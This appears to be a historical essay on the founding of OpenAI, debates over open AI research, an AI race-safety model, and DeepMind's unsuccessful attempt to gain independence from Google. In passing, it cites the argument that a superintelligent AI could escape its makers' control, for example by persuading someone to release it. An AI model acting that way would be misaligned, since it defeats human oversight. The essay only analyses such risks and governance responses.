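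The emails show that Musk had agreed to Altman's plan in June, so he can't have got the idea of a rival lab from a meeting in August. But Hassabis's complaint looks more reasonable given that Musk hosted DeepMind's safety board seven weeks after agreeing to help found a competitor. Hoffman was not among the five people Altman named in June, but by December he was one of OpenAI's donors. He could have joined for many reasons, and he didn't need to know DeepMind's secrets to donate.

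The two accounts are also compatible. Musk may have learned nothing technical at SpaceX and still left more determined to build a rival, because he had watched Google's leaders dismiss the danger. He reacted similarly to a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's launch, which he later described to his co-founders as "extremely alarming", according to The Verge's article on the trial, *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*.

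The board had little chance of working anyway. Google executives were helping to oversee a company that Google owned, Musk was planning to compete with it, and no published account describes the board as having any power to stop DeepMind from doing anything.

### The autumn drafts

Altman kept revising the safety part of his plan. In October he proposed a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. He and Musk would be the first two members and might add three more over the following year. Musk answered that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

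On 20 November Altman proposed a nonprofit called YC AI. He, Musk and Ilya Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The lab would need the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

This was a real constraint, but the founders would choose the outsiders who were supposed to check them. It also applied only to release. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous before its release, for instance by persuading someone to let it out. A veto over release works much better against customers who misuse a system than against a system its makers can't control.

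Musk disliked the structure for other reasons. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and wrote that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to show that he had questioned the nonprofit from the start. But in another email that month, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", an American charity, so he seems to have been undecided, and both sides in the lawsuit could cite his 2015 emails.

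Musk suggested naming the charity Freemind, because it would be the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also said he would give it time he would otherwise spend on SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". Altman suggested a name related to Alan Turing. Musk was open to this but wanted to avoid any association with the Turing test, because it sounded too much like replacing humans, which he had quarrelled with Page about that July.

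### The billion dollars

On 22 November Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe who was recruiting for the lab, sent Musk a draft announcement. The founders had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and proposed $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

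OpenAI launched on 11 December. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, and said that together they had committed $1 billion. It expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years.

OpenAI also received only a small fraction of the money pledged to it. In a reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had raised roughly $135 million in total, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk had claimed in 2023 that he had given about $100 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that under cross-examination he said he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms." He added that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without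 him.

Musk admitted at the trial that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars. He said he stopped giving because he lost faith in the people running OpenAI. His last quarterly payment of $5 million came in May 2017, although he kept paying rent for OpenAI's office until 2020, according to AIChief's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*. The payments stopped during the founders' fight over control of the organisation. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half, and quotes Altman saying that they were running it "on a shoestring".

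Musk may have meant his promise when he made it, but he chose the billion-dollar figure for how it would sound next to Google's spending, not as a budget. A researcher deciding in December 2015 whether to leave Google had no way of knowing that.

The announcement was also calmer than the emails. It described human-level AI as something that could greatly benefit society or damage it "if built or used incorrectly", and did not mention extinction, superintelligence or Google. Musk had told Altman three days earlier that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and many of the researchers the founders wanted thought talk of extinction was silly. Earlier worriers had written papers to convince such researchers of the danger. OpenAI's founders could offer them jobs whether or not they were convinced.

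### Recruiting against DeepMind

At 11:30 on the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" the next day to everyone joining OpenAI. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" recruits at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. He wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Altman soon reported that Sutskever was committed and that everyone felt great. He wrote that the recruits were saying DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

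Altman's email doesn't prove that DeepMind made such offers, although DeepMind had an obvious reason to. He was passing on a rumour while asking his main donor for permission to spend more. His account of the recruits' mood deserves similar caution, though it fits the fact that most of them then turned down a good deal of money.

Brockman set out the figures on 21 February 2016, when he asked Musk for advice about pay. OpenAI had first offered each member of the founding team a salary of $175,000. The day after the launch it added $100,000 and asked each of them for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". They also received a small stake in Y Combinator, 0.25% each, which was worth about $260,000 on Brockman's assumptions. New recruits would get $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000. He listed what some of the same people could earn, or were already earning, elsewhere:

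| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind: $250,000 a year, perhaps $300,000 after negotiation |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook: about $1.25 million a year, offered verbally |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook: $800,000 a year, much of it in stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google: $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year |

Zaremba gave up a lot of money to join OpenAI, assuming Facebook would have put its offer in writing, while Schulman gave up almost nothing by choosing OpenAI over DeepMind. Tulloch had nearly said yes but was worried about the pay cut. Goodfellow said money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house near San Francisco. He joined that spring and went back to Google about a year later. The mission let OpenAI hire good researchers for less, sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars less, but pay still mattered. The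 mission also had several parts, so someone could join to publish freely, or to work with Sutskever, without worrying about extinction at all.

Musk told Brockman to offer more. Without the best people in the world, he wrote, OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A month earlier, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at the board game Go, a feat many experts had thought was still a decade away.

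Musk had some basis for the accusation. As an early investor he had known Hassabis for years, and Hassabis did hope that one team would build AGI. But Hassabis wanted that team to stop and make its machine safe, not to let the machine rule the world. Musk seems to have made up his mind about Hassabis early. Brockman testified in 2026 that the first question he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI with Altman was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Musk was suing Brockman by then, so Brockman had reason to make him look obsessed with a competitor, but Musk's own emails support that description.

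Sutskever was much less alarmed than Musk, the most frightened person in the conversation. Musk had written on 19 February that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He was paying for OpenAI, and he said it needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Researchers still had several hard problems to solve, he said, and were doing "pretty badly" with language. He thought a conventionally significant result within nine months was possible because OpenAI had very good people.

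### Should AI be open?

OpenAI publicly responded to the fear that a single owner would control powerful AI by promising to give AI to everyone. At the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected the lab's systems to surpass human intelligence, but that anything it developed "will be available to everyone". Levy asked whether this would help a Dr Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs working together could stop the occasional bad actor, but that nobody could stop a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else.

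Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that the founders were worried about the wrong danger. Altman and Levy had both discussed who would use a superintelligence, taking for granted that someone could control it. Alexander thought people should be relieved if even Dr Evil managed to control one, because it was more likely that nobody could. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who will test her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish. Dr Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time. Dr Good's best hope is that most of the talented researchers join her and give her a big lead. If she publishes her work, Dr Amoral or anyone else less careful than she is can download it, skip the tests and finish first.

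Alexander's argument assumed that AI would undergo a "hard takeoff", improving very quickly, and that a superintelligence would be difficult to control. He supported the first assumption by pointing out that it took about twenty million years to get from animals with sharp horns to apes with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a machine as clever as a cow might need little more than additional hardware to become cleverer than people. In that case, researchers would have very little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody could manage, and handing out copies in that interval would be pointless.

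Alexander then asked whether the founders' fear of monopoly could make openness worth the risk in any scenario. If AI improves slowly, he argued, competitors and governments can deal with a monopoly, as they had with Microsoft's. If it improves so fast that its owner could defeat the American army before anyone noticed, someone malicious could do the same with OpenAI's published code. He wrote that even Larry Page ruling the world would be far less bad than the likely destruction of humanity.

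Alexander was too relaxed about slow takeoff. A company could become extremely powerful over ten years without doing anything sudden enough to make a government act, and a government might prefer sharing that power to breaking it up. Bostrom had counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so a rule nobody could ever overthrow would belong on the same scale as extinction. But Alexander did identify a serious problem with Altman's reply to Levy. Many good AIs can restrain a bad one only if defence is about as easy as attack. If one person can release an engineered disease more easily than a thousand can stop it, spreading the technology widely makes everyone less safe.

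On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay. He wrote that open sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger. The first released copies of the email had his name blacked out, but readers guessed that he had sent it. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the version from the trial, which has his signature.

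Hassabis had a commercial interest in the question, because a rival that gave its software away could attract researchers and make DeepMind look secretive. A few months later, The Verge reports, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. But Hassabis's objection also followed from his long-standing plan to pause near the end of development and make AGI safe, which was incompatible with publishing everything he knew.

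Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument accurately and did not dispute it. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. The "open" in OpenAI, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

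OpenAI later relied heavily on that word to show that Musk had never expected it to publish everything. The word alone is weak evidence, since he was answering a busy thread on a Saturday morning. The November drafts are better evidence. Altman had told him then that a board would decide whether to release dangerous technology, and Musk had objected to other parts of the plan but not to that one. In March 2016 Brockman also sent him a proposed answer for Wired, which said it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk said it sounded good.

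So the founders never privately intended to release everything, despite what Altman told Levy, and they admitted this to a journalist three months later. The remark about recruitment is more damaging because it shows that Sutskever valued openness partly as a way to attract researchers who liked to publish. Openness also had a sincere purpose, but OpenAI could stop being open once it had hired them.

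His reply also raised the same difficulty as DeepMind's plan. Someone would have to recognise when AGI was getting close and stop publishing in time, and nobody could take back what OpenAI had already published. Although the two organisations disagreed about how to begin, their plans for the final stage were similar. Once OpenAI stopped publishing, it would be a private lab with a secret lead, asking everyone else to trust it.

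In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) separated kinds of openness that OpenAI's founders had treated as one. A lab can share its code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, goals or how capable its systems are. He thought openness was mostly good in the short run and had complex effects in the long run, but openness about safety techniques looked good in both. The distinction was useful for OpenAI because a lab can teach competitors how to control a system without teaching them how to build it. In practice the two are often hard to separate, since a technique for making a system obey people may also make it more useful.

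### The counterweight argument

The claim that a well-meaning lab should build AGI because a less trustworthy one otherwise will is the counterweight argument. Altman's first email contains it in three sentences. Spelled out, it needs at least these premises:

1. Someone will build AGI, and nobody can prevent it.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain enormous power over everyone else.
3. The current leader would use that power badly, or would be careless about safety.
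4. A new lab could catch up, or get close enough to restrain the leader.
5. The new lab would stay more trustworthy than the leader, even when competing with it.
6. The extra competition would do less harm than the new lab does good.

Altman gave no reason for thinking that nobody could stop AI. He was probably right that no one could prevent it forever, since it needs no rare material and promises huge profits, but delaying it might have been possible. As recently as that March, he had asked governments for rules to slow down "the bad guys". He also believed that a project could hire many of the fifty best researchers. If so, progress depended heavily on a few dozen people, some of whom might have agreed to go slower. OpenAI's founders talked to many of those people in 2015, mostly to offer them jobs.

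The idea that the winner takes everything depends on a hard takeoff, or something close to one. Alexander saw that this was a problem for the plan to distribute AI. A hard takeoff leaves no time to distribute anything safely. If takeoff is slow, several companies will probably have similar systems, and keeping Google from being first matters much less. The counterweight argument works best if the speed of takeoff is in between, so that a lead of a year or so gives the leader lasting power but leaves others time to respond. OpenAI's founders may have expected such a future, but they seldom said so in the emails.

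Musk had more reason to distrust Page than Hassabis. Page seemed not to care whether machines replaced people, and the failure of the safety board made this more worrying. Hassabis had asked Google for a ban on military use and for independent oversight of AGI, had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, and wrote to Musk in 2016 to argue for more caution. Musk could reasonably have feared that Page would overrule Hassabis, but in the emails he often treated Hassabis himself as the threat.

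Catching up with Google was expensive and made OpenAI dependent on companies that had their own reasons to want AGI. Amazon's cloud business was a donor from the first day. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early model of a new supercomputer. He described OpenAI as a nonprofit trying to develop safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By September, less than a year after it was founded to keep Google from building AGI first, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft for computing. Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk said the offer made him feel nauseous. Altman said he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop that requirement.

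OpenAI's founders could only promise that it would remain trustworthy, and they soon began to doubt one another. Anyone who distrusts the existing labs and trusts himself can accept every premise in the list, make the same promise, and found another lab, as some of OpenAI's own donors and employees later did.

The argument has some merit. If Google had been about to build AGI alone under an owner who didn't care what happened to humanity, a second lab would have been worth a considerable risk. OpenAI also gave worried researchers an employer that at least said it agreed with them. But the argument's conclusion depends on whether a bad winner would be more dangerous than a closer race, and no released email from 2015 contains an attempt to compare the two.

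### What more teams and more information do to a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, published two years before OpenAI was founded, provided a simple way to make the comparison. In the model, a team's level of safety, s, slows it down, but if the team wins, s is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The variable e measures how much a team minds losing, and at e = 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster. The full version has n teams, each with a capability between 0 and μ.

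Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is δse/μ. But the team was going to win 1/n of the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which costs it δ/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

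s = μ / (ne)

More teams therefore means less safety, because each team has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking risks. Stronger enmity also reduces safety. A larger μ increases it, because winning then depends more on ability than on cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two ignorant teams would take no risks.

Now suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, so that the leader, as before, can safely choose only s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so extra teams make the leader's position tighter. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is:

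| Teams | If nobody knows any capability | If everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

"Racing to the Precipice," a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, reached the surprising conclusion that information about teams' capabilities could make the race more dangerous. In its model, a team that doesn't know where it stands takes the precautions suited to an average race, while teams that know they are nearly tied skip almost all safety precautions.

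The table shows why the counterweight argument can persuade a founder and alarm everyone else. Suppose DeepMind is alone and OpenAI's founders are considering whether to start a second team of similar ability, with all capabilities known. If they think a DeepMind victory is as bad as disaster, staying out is worth nothing to them. Entering is worth 1/6, because the race ends safely one time in three and they win half of those times, so they should enter. But their entry reduces the chance of a safe outcome from certainty to one in three, which is worse for anyone who doesn't care which lab wins.

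The result changes if the founders are less hostile. At e = 0.4, a safe DeepMind victory is worth 0.6 to them and entering is worth about 0.52, so they should stay out. The decision to found OpenAI therefore depended on how bad a DeepMind victory would be, and Musk's judgment was least reliable on that question.

OpenAI's founders could fairly object that the model assumes a lone team would be perfectly careful. A company with no rival might still be reckless, from overconfidence or because its owner doesn't mind if machines replace people. They could also say that if Facebook, Baidu and others were already racing DeepMind towards AGI, adding one more lab did much less harm, since going from five teams to six raises the danger by only about two percentage points. But Musk's emails are almost entirely about DeepMind, and going from one team to two raises the danger more than any other step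 in the table.

The model also applies to openness. Publishing research shrinks the leader's Δ by helping rivals catch up, and it reveals how far ahead the leader is. But a lab that convincingly promises to share AGI's benefits lowers e for its rivals, because they have less reason to mind losing. Brockman hoped for something like this when he wrote in November 2015 that OpenAI should enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning". OpenAI probably raised e instead when it announced a billion dollars in funding and competed with DeepMind for recruits by arguing that DeepMind lacked the right values.

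In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. Setting OpenAI up as a non-profit was supposed to make it safer than Google, but he wrote that it "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because people there felt less urgency.

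## 2015–2019: DeepMind tries to win independence from Google

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. A player often has around 250 legal moves, so a computer can't look far ahead by checking every sequence of moves, and nobody had found a simple rule for telling who is winning in the middle of a game.

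AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and to judge positions. DeepMind's researchers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it correctly predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned which moves led to wins. The researchers used games of this kind to train another network to look at a position and estimate who would win. During a match, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations before each move. At each step it looked next at the move with the highest value of

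Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is a position and a is a move. Q is how well the move has turned out in the continuations explored, and P is the first network's estimate of how likely a strong player would be to choose it. N(s) counts how often the program has explored from this position, N(s, a) counts how often it has tried this move, and c sets how readily it tries new moves. The program therefore began with the moves people would play, but the more it explored a move, the more the results mattered. In the second game, AlphaGo chose a move that it estimated a human player would make one time in ten thousand. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

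According to Hodson, 280 million people watched the Go match. If experts could be wrong about Go by ten years, they could be wrong about AGI too, so the founders had reason to settle quickly who would control it. The match was weaker evidence about AGI itself, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of practice games. Researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson they doubted that success in simulated worlds would lead to AGI, because real life rarely provides a score.

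AlphaGo brought Google excellent publicity and showed that it owned one of the best AI labs in the world. Google had also supplied the specialised chips that AlphaGo ran on in Seoul. AlphaGo's success strengthened the founders' bargaining position, but it also gave Google more reason to keep DeepMind.

### A board of nine

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) gives the fullest account of Project Mario, the founders' name for their attempt to loosen Google's control. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to a blogger's review (tianpan.co, 2026), so he knows DeepMind's side of the story much better than Google's.

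The founders saw an opportunity in 2015, when Google reorganised itself as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet. DeepMind could leave Google and become a separate company within the group. Its board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. On this 3-3-3 board, neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could win a vote without at least two outsiders, so Google's executives would no longer be able to order DeepMind to hand over AGI.

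The plan was legally weak because Alphabet would still own DeepMind, and an owner can normally replace a company's directors. Alphabet could have accepted the board and then dismissed the directors after the first decision it disliked. Lawyers could have protected them, for example with a special share whose votes count many times over on any proposal to remove a director, but Alphabet would have had to agree to that too. Even a board that Alphabet couldn't dismiss would have run a company that depended on Alphabet for money and computers.

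Finding outsiders whom both DeepMind and Google trusted was also difficult. The safety board that met at SpaceX in 2015 had included Musk, who was already planning a competitor to DeepMind.

By 2016 the negotiators had produced a term sheet, a short list of the main points of a deal. Companies use term sheets to find out whether they agree before paying lawyers to write the full contract. Term sheets are usually not binding, and English courts will not normally force two parties to finish negotiating. This one made it more embarrassing for Google to back out, but did not prevent Google from doing so.

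Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected that AI was central to Google's products. Alphabet's other separate companies worked on projects such as self-driving cars and extending human life, which Google could do without. AI was already improving Google's search results, translations and advertising, and Pichai was saying publicly that Google would become an "AI-first" company.

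Mallaby describes considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. Pichai's objection to DeepMind's independence was reasonable, though he can seem short-sighted in DeepMind's version of events, and the founders' own beliefs supported it. They wanted independence because they thought AGI would be the most powerful technology ever made. If they were right, Google would be giving up control of the most valuable thing it owned; otherwise, DeepMind was only a very good research lab and hardly needed a special governance structure.

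### The plan to walk away

DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power with Google unless they could leave, so they considered leaving. They planned to raise $5 billion from other investors to fund an independent DeepMind. Reid Hoffman, whom Hassabis suspected of using the SpaceX meeting to help start OpenAI, promised $1 billion of it.

Independence would have been expensive for DeepMind. Hodson reports that in 2017 it spent £200 million on staff, charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services and lost £282 million. In 2019 it lost £477 million (about $660 million). At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted seven or eight years. It would have run out sooner because an independent DeepMind would have lost its income from Alphabet and had to buy its own computing.

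The founders also couldn't take the company with them. Google owned its shares, software and patents, so they would have had to buy DeepMind back or start again with whichever employees followed them. Those employees had contracts with notice periods, and some were waiting for money from the 2014 sale. The founders were waiting for money too, which gave them another reason to stay. Hodson estimated Hassabis's stake at about £100 million, and a source close to the company told him that Alphabet had postponed the founders' payouts by two years.

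Four-fifths of the money was still missing, and even Hoffman's part was only a promise. OpenAI had received only a small part of the $1 billion its donors pledged. Hoffman was one of those donors, and in 2017 he joined the board of Microsoft, Google's old rival, so his money would have brought DeepMind new conflicts. The plan might still have worked as a threat, because losing a few dozen of DeepMind's best researchers at once would have hurt Google badly. But Google would have had to know about the threat and believe it, and Hassabis had always depended on Google's computers more than he liked.

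### The "global interest company"

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff that it would become a "global interest company", a legal form that did not exist. The name suggested a worldwide version of Britain's community interest companies, which must use their assets for a stated public purpose. Mustafa Suleyman later wrote in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) that an independent board of trustees was to oversee the mission while an ordinary board of directors ran the business.

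The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had asked for a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the passage. British charities often use a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The members receive no profits and promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. This would have solved the main problem with the 3-3-3 board, since a company without shares has no owner who can dismiss its directors.

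But the members of such a company can usually dismiss its directors, so the founders would still have had to decide who the members were and who would replace them. They also needed Google to give up all or most of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority of Alphabet's votes and could probably have made this happen, though other shareholders might have sued them for giving away an asset worth billions of dollars. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a partial spin-out was another option. That would have been easier to explain to shareholders, but it would have left Alphabet with some of its power over DeepMind.

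Telling the staff was a gamble. Hassabis's best protection against Google was his employees' loyalty, and they would now be angry if Google refused. But Google had signed nothing final, and the announcement gave worried researchers a reason to stay. Google could take as long as it liked to answer while still benefiting from their work.

That October DeepMind launched an "ethics and society" unit to study the effects of new technologies, as *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. DeepMind didn't need Google's permission for the unit to publish research and give advice, but the unit had no say in who would own AGI.

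### Fifteen billion dollars

Under the most generous terms, discussed in 2018, Alphabet would have provided $15 billion over ten years. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. For a while, the commitment would have prevented Alphabet from overruling an independent board by threatening to stop funding DeepMind.

The funding would still have been a promise by one company to pay another, and if Alphabet had stopped paying, DeepMind would have had to sue the source of nearly all its income. Shane Legg had estimated in 2011 that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. Money promised in 2018 would have run out at about that time, when DeepMind would be spending the most and its independence would matter most. No amount of money would have guaranteed DeepMind access to Google's chips.

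DeepMind's leaders made their case to Alphabet's board in 2018, and according to Mallaby they appealed both to the race for AI and to the public's fear of it. They argued that Alphabet should spend heavily because competitors could catch up with a lab that ran short of money. They also argued that public fear was a reason to let DeepMind govern itself, since people might accept AGI more readily from a body with a public purpose than from a company that already knew a great deal about them. The second argument was timely, because thousands of Google's employees were protesting that year against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and newspapers were full of stories about how technology companies used personal data.

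The case for spending did not fit well with the case for independence. If the race was close, Alphabet had good reason to keep control of its best lab and quickly use the lab's work in products. Alphabet more or less accepted the case for spending and ignored the case for independence. It continued to cover DeepMind's growing losses but kept all of the company's shares.

The founders seem to have believed what they told the board, since Legg had warned about an arms race years before. But they also used the fear of AGI to ask for $15 billion and independence from Google. They hoped this fear, which had helped them sell the company on good terms in 2014, would help them get much of it back.

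### How the talks ended

Most of the people who might have rescued the negotiations left their posts before the talks ended. Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and moved to a job at Google that December. In the same month, Pichai replaced Page as head of Alphabet. Hodson had described Page as DeepMind's sympathiser at the highest level. Pichai, who now made the final decision, thought AI was too important to Google to let go.

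In late April 2021 Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort was over. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had called off the talks. Google thought independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind, according to The Verge's summary, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The founders had needed that money to build AGI and to make independence affordable. A DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had explored different structures "over the years" and was proud to have "operational autonomy", which means control over day-to-day decisions, not ownership.

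Google's Advanced Technology Review Council would now review DeepMind's research and how people used it. Most of the council's members were senior Google executives, although DeepMind's founders had asked in 2014 for a check on Google's executives.

The independent accounts support the outline of Mallaby's story. The Journal's reporter, Parmy Olson, citing people familiar with the plans, described years of talks, a nonprofit-style structure and a refusal by Google. Her book *Supremacy* also describes the plan for a global interest company. Hodson, writing in early 2019 while the talks were still going on, did not mention them but reported that control of DeepMind was "coming to a crunch point". The evidence for the $5 billion plan and Hoffman's promise depends more heavily on Mallaby, whose sources wanted readers to know how hard they had tried.

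The talks also cast doubt on whether the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was as strong as Hodson's source said. If the founders had been confident that it gave them control of AGI, they would probably not have spent years asking for a new structure. They may have wanted protection for more than the finished AGI, or the agreement may have been weaker than the source believed.

### Panels without power

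DeepMind and Google also set up panels of outsiders for less ambitious purposes. In February 2016 Suleyman started DeepMind Health, whose app, Streams, would warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed confidential hospital records, so he appointed an Independent Review Panel of respected people from British health care and technology. He promised that patients' data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". The British information commissioner later found that one of the partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patients' data.

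Hodson reports that one panel member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, who can see a company's papers and vote on its decisions, and that Suleyman had scoffed at the request. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that its members had more freedom than directors, because they owed the company no duty of confidentiality and could criticise it in public.

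Huppert was right that publicity can be powerful, but critics have to find out about a decision before they can object to it. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google's new health division would absorb the Streams team. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without a hospital's consent and that Google could not use the data for its other products. But the panel could not block the move and soon closed. The episode is awkward for Suleyman because, in Mallaby's account, he pressed Google harder than anyone else at DeepMind for outside oversight of AGI, yet by Hodson's account he refused real power to the outsiders who oversaw his own division.

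On 26 March 2019, Google announced its own AI ethics council, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

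The council's collapse, usually remembered as a political quarrel, also shows how little power Google had given up. Google chose the members and the subjects they would discuss, did not have to follow their advice, and could dissolve the council at will. DeepMind's founders wanted a board that Google could not dissolve, and Google never agreed to one.

### Hassabis and Suleyman look back

Hassabis eventually concluded that "safety isn't about governance structures". In Mallaby's book, he puts more weight on having a say in important decisions. He had spent years on lawyers and term sheets without success, while his research had made him one of the most influential scientists in the world. An influential person can respond to events that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. OpenAI's nonprofit board, the best-known structure elsewhere, did not inspire much confidence either, since it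 dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

But DeepMind's experience is poor evidence that governance structures don't work, because it never got one. It shows that a company is unwilling to give up control of something valuable. Hassabis also had an obvious reason to decide that such a structure was unimportant, since he had failed to get one. And any influence he had inside Google depended on Google's willingness to grant it. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of both. This gave Hassabis much more power inside Google, but it also made DeepMind responsible for Google's main AI products and therefore harder than ever to separate.

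In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google abolished the post of chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily work, reports to Pichai. In Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), three engineers said DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

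Pichai may still listen to Hassabis, and influence of that kind leaves few public traces. The following month, Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched an institute to study how society should prepare for AGI. Each of the institute's articles carries a notice that its views do not represent Google's policy, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*.

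Suleyman, by contrast, argued in *The Coming Wave* that companies still needed new legal forms to balance profit with a public purpose. In 2022 he and Hoffman helped found Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public as well as the shareholders. Inflection kept that legal form, but it did not prevent Suleyman and most of the staff from leaving two years later for Microsoft, where he ran the consumer AI business.

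### What happened to the ban on weapons

In 2014, the founders had also made Google accept a ban on military use. Google made a similar commitment in June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, when it pledged in its new AI Principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

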